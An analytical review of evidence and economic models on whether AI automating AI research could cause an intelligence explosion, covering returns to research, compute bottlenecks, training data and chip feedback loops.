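In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence depended on what companies chose to release. METR's access was an improvement, but Anthropic chose to grant it and decided what the public could see.

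Outsiders can run benchmarks on public models without the company's cooperation, and these benchmarks are the best evidence of what AI can do when someone else has defined the task. But they can greatly exaggerate AI's effect on research. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Making training code efficient is only one of many things a lab has to do, so a 52x speed-up on this test doesn't mean Anthropic's research became 52 times as fast.

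The tests are also becoming too easy to measure the best models' abilities. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, but could not determine whether it could handle much longer ones, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. A forecaster who relies on public benchmarks could miss an acceleration because the scores are already close to their maximum.

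Another approach is to look at the discoveries themselves. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR *Notes*, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

Records like these have a big advantage over polls because they count actual results, such as proofs and security flaws, rather than relying on people's sense of their own productivity. A sustained rise across several fields, beginning when models became good enough to help, would be evidence that AI is producing results and not just more activity. But it wouldn't show how fast a particular lab is improving its models. The rise might also be due to more people searching, and a count gives trivial results the same weight as important ones.

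The opposite result would be just as hard to apply to the labs. They keep their most valuable training methods secret, so public records of algorithms could show no speedup while private progress doubled. Progress in mathematics and cybersecurity is also a poor proxy for progress in AI research, where results are harder to check. Public discoveries are most useful for checking broad claims that AI is accelerating science, and much less useful for testing METR's estimate.

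### Why a doubled pace may not keep rising

An acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with every outside input held fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were not fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by his estimate multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year even if labour doesn't improve. Investors and customers pay for that compute, and nobody knows how much of the 2x pace would remain if they stopped.

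A second difficulty, as Cotra points out, is that the easy discoveries tend to be made first. If AI stopped improving at research today, Anthropic would still get a large labour uplift from using it, but each discovery would be harder than the last, so progress would gradually slow towards its old pace. The uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at 2x, and grow faster still to exceed 2x. Whether it can depends on whether research gains outpace the growing difficulty of research.

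Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in capability recently produced a large rise in useful labour.
- **More labour increases the total research effort.** The evidence counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit from the start, but the shortage could still become serious later.
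- **More research effort produces better AI.** He thinks this link is slightly stronger than he did, since some of the recent progress came from new training methods that turned out to be unusually productive.

A feedback loop can be too weak overall even if one part of it is very strong. For example, AI might multiply the research workforce every few months while the extra workers wait for chips. So Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence, which he thinks could go either way. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he considers more than society can handle.

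## Whether research gains outpace the growing difficulty of research

Once AI does all AI research, progress keeps accelerating only if research labour grows fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries. Economists have a standard equation for this relationship, and most forecasts of a software-driven explosion use some version of it.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues model the speed at which software improves as

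dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

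Under full automation, more efficient software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. E is therefore proportional to A, and substituting A for E gives

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves whenever λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

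Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add the times together:

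4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. With slightly different exponents, λ = 0.7 and β = 1, progress slows instead, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.76 | 1 | 1.23 |
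| Length of the ninth doubling | About 2 weeks | 4.5 months | About 2 years |
| Time for all nine doublings | 17 months | 3.4 years | 9 years |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times better in every column. So AI keeps improving even when r is below 1, but more and more slowly.

The end of the fast column is not realistic, because software would become infinitely good after about 19 months if the doubling times kept shrinking. Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, and Ord has examined what changes when it comes in rounds.

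### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. According to Chan and colleagues, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research over time to keep progressing at the same rate.

This is good evidence that β is above zero, and therefore that a fixed human workforce would make slower and slower progress. It doesn't show that r is below 1, because a field can need many more researchers every decade and still have an r above 1 if its technology doubles more often than its research effort does.

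Still, AI software would have to be an unusually favourable field. The values MacAskill and Moorhouse chose for technology as a whole, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, give an r of only about 0.31. Bloom and colleagues also measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't, as in a software-driven explosion.

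### Estimates of r for AI

In principle, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison for the research organisation Forethought. Using the number of human researchers as the measure of effort and evidence from several areas of computer science, they found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which implies an r above 1. They concluded that the first AI able to fully automate AI research might produce far more advanced AI within months, even without new chips.

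In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) published estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models, using the number of academic papers in each field to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data fit either an explosion or a fizzle.

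Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. Many language models, for example, use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Papers are also a poor measure of the work of training large models, so Ho and Whitfill tried another method using data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled. In natural logarithms, with compute making up two-thirds of research spending:

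r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is just below the threshold, even for the field with the highest estimate from paper counts. But OpenAI also uses ideas from academics, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting academics would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r, unless their ideas rarely work at the scale of the largest models.

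So the estimates suggest that r is above 1, but they fall well short of establishing it. They also mostly leave out a possible shortage of compute for experiments, which would cut r to a third of its value in one simple version of the model.

### A λ that is hard to believe

Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume a λ below 1, to allow for duplicated work. In a footnote, Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates above 1 "unrealistic" and attribute them to a shortage of data.

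The problem is that they have only one average rate of software progress for each field. If research effort and software both grow steadily, the equation requires that

λ × growth of effort = β × growth of software

This determines the ratio of λ to β but not their individual values. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 fits the same history as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, and r is about 1.39 in both cases.

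An implausible λ therefore doesn't refute the estimate of r, but it suggests that the data barely constrain the model. It weakens the 17-month forecast much more, because how fast progress accelerates depends on λ even if r stays the same. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.43, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so the pace takes about 37 months to rise tenfold. Software would also have to become roughly a million times better in that time, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation, and it might reach its limits first.

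### What the past says about a future with fixed hardware

All these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for instance, greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs but has relatively little advantage in small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the estimates of r to be too high for a fixed stock of chips.

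The bias could be large. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of software, using the lower rate instead would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 0.6. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached the related conclusion that the algorithms that help most at large scale also tend to need the most compute to find and test.

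Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they match the available training compute. After that, even brilliant automated researchers would make no further progress without more chips. But they also suggest that past progress might understate what is possible with fixed compute. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to look, and might find algorithms that nobody has tried to invent.

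### More researchers or better ones

The value of r also depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI, E is proportional to A by definition. But existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Better training efficiency gives a company more capable researchers rather than more of them, so a forecaster has to decide how many ordinary researchers each one is worth.

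Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers, E, rises in proportion to training efficiency, A, which they admit is questionable. If E instead grows as A^c, research accelerates when r × c > 1. So r must exceed 0.5 if c is 2, but must exceed 2 if c is 0.5. The uncertainty in c is as large as the uncertainty in r.

Chan and colleagues suggest that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, which would make a high c plausible. But Ho and Whitfill point out that a forecaster who cares about intelligence should perhaps measure progress in intelligence too. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

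### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation doesn't limit the speed of research, so under it a company with enough AI researchers could make a decade of progress in five minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that hires any number of today's engineers. They couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, some of which would depend on earlier ones.

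AI research has similar constraints. Training runs take time, and Lambert argues that it is hard to find useful work for a very large number of agents. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that let more researchers work productively at once, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

He argues that an intelligence explosion depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, r works as the usual test. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 would therefore no longer guarantee an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

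Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of an AI share knowledge easily, so he expects a large one-off improvement in how well researchers work together. One weakness, which Lambert also raised, is that copies think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though companies may eventually learn to make their AIs more varied.

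Nobody has measured these limits well. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related experiment that METR ran with that task. An agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished more slowly. This is modest evidence that extra AI labour can lose its value quickly, since the agent's results came from a single run and the experiment varied spending rather than the number of agents.

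### Simulating the explosion

Knowing that r is above 1 isn't enough to determine how much progress happens before the acceleration ends. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this for Forethought with a simple simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and computing power stays fixed from then on. The results depend most on the initial speed-up, r, and the distance to the limits of software.

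The company suddenly has 900 times as much research labour, but progress initially speeds up by much less because compute is scarce and research is hard to do in parallel. In Davidson and Houlden's simplest calculation, the 30 copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and their thinking speed contributes another factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall AI progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for software, with a median of 8, relative to the pace in 2020–2024. Part of this speed-up may already have happened, since METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026.

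**The returns to research.** Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Include improvements made after pretraining (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Stop the growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the benefit of ever-larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
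| Allow for worsening returns by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates. Small changes in their judgement could move the median back to the threshold. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 in the same steps would give a final r of about 1.0, while using 2.5 would give about 1.5.

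**The limits of software.** Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10²⁸ computing operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning. Matching people would therefore make software 10,000 times more efficient. They think it could go well beyond that, because people can't study for thousands of years and spend only a small part of their lives learning about their own field. They put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away, and assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it.

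The simulation gives these probabilities, in years of overall AI progress at recent rates:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

They assume that software produced half of recent progress, so matching three years of overall progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

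The initial jump matters more to these results than the term "intelligence explosion" suggests. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Davidson and Houlden's r falls to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. By then, the feedback loop has made progress 10–15% faster than it was immediately after the jump. Chan and colleagues' calculation has no jump, so the feedback loop produces the entire tenfold acceleration. Evidence against rapid acceleration would therefore weaken Chan and colleagues' figure much more than Davidson and Houlden's.

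### Is the simulation too precise for its inputs?

Some readers objected that Davidson and Houlden's formal model made guesses look like evidence. In particular, they asked what justified the estimate that a better learning algorithm could make AI 3 to 30 times more efficient than the brain, when known physics would also allow a factor of 300 or 3 million. They also complained that much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from guesses by five AI lab employees.

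Davidson largely conceded the point about the learning algorithm. He described that number as a catch-all for improvements that nobody had thought of, and agreed that a much wider range, with more weight on extreme explosions, would be reasonable. But he denied that the model was too elaborate, because its core is four lines of code and writing it down lets others replace his guesses with their own. He also argued that the paper contains evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of progress would require roughly a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than many technologies have achieved, so returns could easily deteriorate before then.

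The critics are right that nobody should treat the 20% figure for ten years of progress in one year as a measured probability, because it depends heavily on where the limits are. The 60% figure for three years of progress depends less on the limits, because that much progress is about a thousandfold gain, well short of even the nearest limit that Davidson and Houlden consider. A more distant limit would only raise the probability. The 60% figure depends more on the initial speed-up, for which surveys and economic models produce roughly similar estimates.

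### How strong the feedback loop is today

All of this describes research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs had both been tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

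They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's researchers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high, and total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity.

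On these numbers, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, a much smaller gap than the factor of 5 to 10 that Naam estimated. But the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on a debatable choice of estimate for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been improving tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. In a note for METR, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

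The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the current value is probably higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic's staff polls were accurate, productivity there also tripled between March and October. Even then, research effort grew by more than 15% per point only if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about seven or eight points over those months, and they may well have gained more.

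## Whether progress can accelerate without more computing power

Most estimates of r, such as Eth and Davidson's, treat research effort mainly as labour. But testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, which takes chips. If better software gives a lab a hundred times as many automated researchers on the same chips, each has a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. Research might then go almost a hundred times as fast or hardly any faster, depending on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

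Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI, Chinese AI companies and the developers of the OLMo 3 models use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. This shows that they value experiments, but it doesn't show how a lab would cope with far more researchers and no more chips.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Labour could substitute for compute if more thinking led to better-designed experiments and eliminated bad ideas before anyone tested them. The two would be complements if every promising idea still needed a large test.

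Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula, effective research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The square-root rule that forecasters often use is the version of this with γ = 0.5.

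Suppose σ is 0.5, the weights are equal, and K and L both start at 1. The formula simplifies to

F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

so research effort also starts at 1. If compute stays fixed and labour grows tenfold, effort rises to 1.82. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to nothing and effort approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Even an infinite number of researchers could only double the lab's research output.

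| Labour, with compute fixed | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The three cases are almost the same when labour doubles but very different when it grows a hundredfold. Experience with modest increases in labour is therefore a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking lab managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. On the numbers above, the managers' answers would have to be accurate to within a few percent to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI agents in place of human researchers. This is more promising, because agents are cheap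 enough to test much larger ratios.

The ceiling on research effort can still be high when the elasticity (σ) is below 1. With equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Getting near the higher ceilings takes a very large amount of labour, though. At σ = 0.9, a thousand times as much labour raises research effort only about 17-fold.

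### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation for software. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips stays fixed, then ask when software quality grows explosively. They conclude that an explosion needs two things: labour must be able to substitute for compute, and self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ and β as in the growth equation, and r = λ/β, the exact requirement depends on σ:

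| Elasticity | Requirement for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, the usual test of r > 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, so r must exceed 1/(1 − γ) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

If compute has a weight of two-thirds, r must exceed 3 in the middle case, well above Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Whitfill and Wu consider the requirement in the last row fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI.

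These requirements apply to growth that keeps accelerating without limit. A lab with σ = 0.9 would not meet them, but it might still make years of progress in months before the shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. An elasticity far below 1 would constrain a software-driven explosion much more than one slightly below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company doubles its compute per researcher if σ is 1, and more than doubles it if σ is higher. Their baseline estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and that the company would use about six times as much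 compute per researcher.

The baseline assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful however large the company's models are. But a lab may need larger experiments to improve larger models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its frontier models. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

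They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Allowing for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is too generous to the baseline because the 0.89 estimate is below the threshold of 1. Neither that estimate nor the 1.49 is statistically distinguishable from 1, so the case for substitutes is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

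The measure of research compute is a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would be the same, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The frontier-size estimate could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

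Even so, there is one good reason to doubt the baseline. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate much, but it wiped the estimate out. The baseline uses somewhat better data, though, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

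### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage. An algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the frontier training run twice as efficient, so the lab still can't run more experiments at the scale of its best model. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs couldn't keep growing, so the number of frontier-size experiments would hold steady rather than fall, but it wouldn't rise with the number of AI researchers.

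Labs could work around limited computing power by learning from small experiments. A lab with enough compute for one full-size experiment can instead run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models. They can, for instance, predict how a large model's error will fall with more data and compute. But small experiments may reveal little about designs that, like the transformer, show most of their advantage at large scale.

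Extrapolation from small experiments also has to keep improving. As Whitfill and Wu point out, if experiments at a thousandth of full size are always good enough, the lab gets a large one-off gain but the conditions for an explosion stay the same. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn as much from experiments at a ten-thousandth of full size, then a millionth. They might manage several such steps, but they can't find out whether a new method improves reasoning by testing it on a model too small to reason at all.

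More capable researchers might also get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's model treats all labour as equally good. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model of this kind because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and raising it is like adding more researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. When experiments are scarce, adding researchers mostly means that more of them wait for the same chips. A gain in capability could help much more if it let AI judge which experiments to run.

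Some research needs little compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a model run faster or getting better performance from a finished one, and to help less with new model designs. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Larger reductions would free chips for experiments. But efficient code eventually approaches the hardware's limits, and further progress would then depend more on experiments that need a lot of compute.

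These replies make it unlikely that σ is zero, since researchers can evidently learn something from experiments that use little computing power. They don't establish that σ is above 1, which an explosion without limit would require. The most plausible result may be in between, where a large increase in AI labour makes research several times faster before a shortage of chips limits further gains.

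### Training data

Models also need data, which could run short even if chips don't. Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI that is more capable than they are.

In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around the shortage of data by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits the same approach, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see the result. Biology suits it less, because laboratory feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. A shortage of data therefore seems less likely to stop AI from improving at AI research than to stop those improvements from spreading to other fields, as Reed also expects.

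Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data, so data won't become a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress was really progress in data. If Millidge is right, a software-driven explosion would need AI to keep producing better data. Labs seem able to gain only once from filtering pretraining text. Post-training data is more promising, because AI could help design the tasks later models practise on. There are hardly any public estimates of what labs spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how scarce it already is.

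### How fast computing power is growing

Forecasters assume a fixed stock of chips to test whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. In practice the stock is growing quickly, though more slowly than it was in 2023. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
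| Total computing capacity | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the latest year |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold a year |

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

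This growth would ease a shortage of compute during an explosion but not end it. In Chan and colleagues' fast case, software becomes about 360 times better in 17 months. Computing capacity growing 2.6-fold a year would not quite quadruple in that time, so AI labour would still grow far faster than the compute for its experiments. The table shows a similar gap even before any explosion, with the capacity to run agents growing much faster than total computing capacity.

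A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. A company can't outgrow the industry indefinitely, because its share would eventually reach 100%. If it started with a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its stock grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, it would own all of it in a little over five years.

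Training runs have grown even faster, with compute for frontier language models increasing about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a lab's research compute grew fourfold a year and its training runs fivefold, the number of frontier-size experiments it could run would fall by a fifth every year. Under Whitfill and Wu's second version, labs may already be running short of compute for these experiments.

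### Three feedback loops

AI could also help supply the chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a software loop and two chip loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. For each loop, Forethought estimates the delay, the chance that the loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once automated, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. The last column is in orders of magnitude of effective compute, so 6 means a millionfold increase.

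| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; less for post-training | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a design into factories, and many more to make the chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

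The feedback loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. For chip technology, Forethought relies on historical data in which each doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If the amount of thinking doubled but laboratory capacity didn't, the gain would be smaller but probably still more than one doubling. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve robot design at all, output more than doubles.

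Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. It gives the software and chip technology loops together about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops about 90%. These probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The estimates of how much room remains for improvement are even rougher. For software, Forethought makes the same comparison with human learning as Davidson and Houlden, but assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations instead of 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would then provide five orders of magnitude of improvement, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible. Existing kinds of chips might provide only two of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology. The other four would require chips that use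 close to the minimum energy physically possible for ordinary computation. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add nine orders of magnitude to chip production.

Progress could still accelerate later if a shortage of compute stops the software loop early. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold gain, and slower explosions driven by hardware follow. In another, software and chip design never accelerate by themselves. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and picks up as robots build more factories, until effective compute is doubling every few months or faster. Showing that software progress would not keep accelerating on its own would therefore rule out an explosion within months of automation, but not one that takes much longer.

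### Loops that fall short alone

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if none could alone. They define explosive growth as growth that is faster than exponential. Some loops are technological, with better chips helping software research and better software helping chip research. Others are economic, because higher output pays for more research and compute.

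Take each thing that accumulates, such as software quality, chip quality or the stock of compute. Let M_ij be the percentage by which the speed of improvement in i rises when the level of j rises by 1%. In the form in which Cunningham and colleagues give the condition, progress accelerates when

ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these numbers, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops. In words, the total feedback, including the feedback that passes through other sectors, has to more than make up for diminishing returns.

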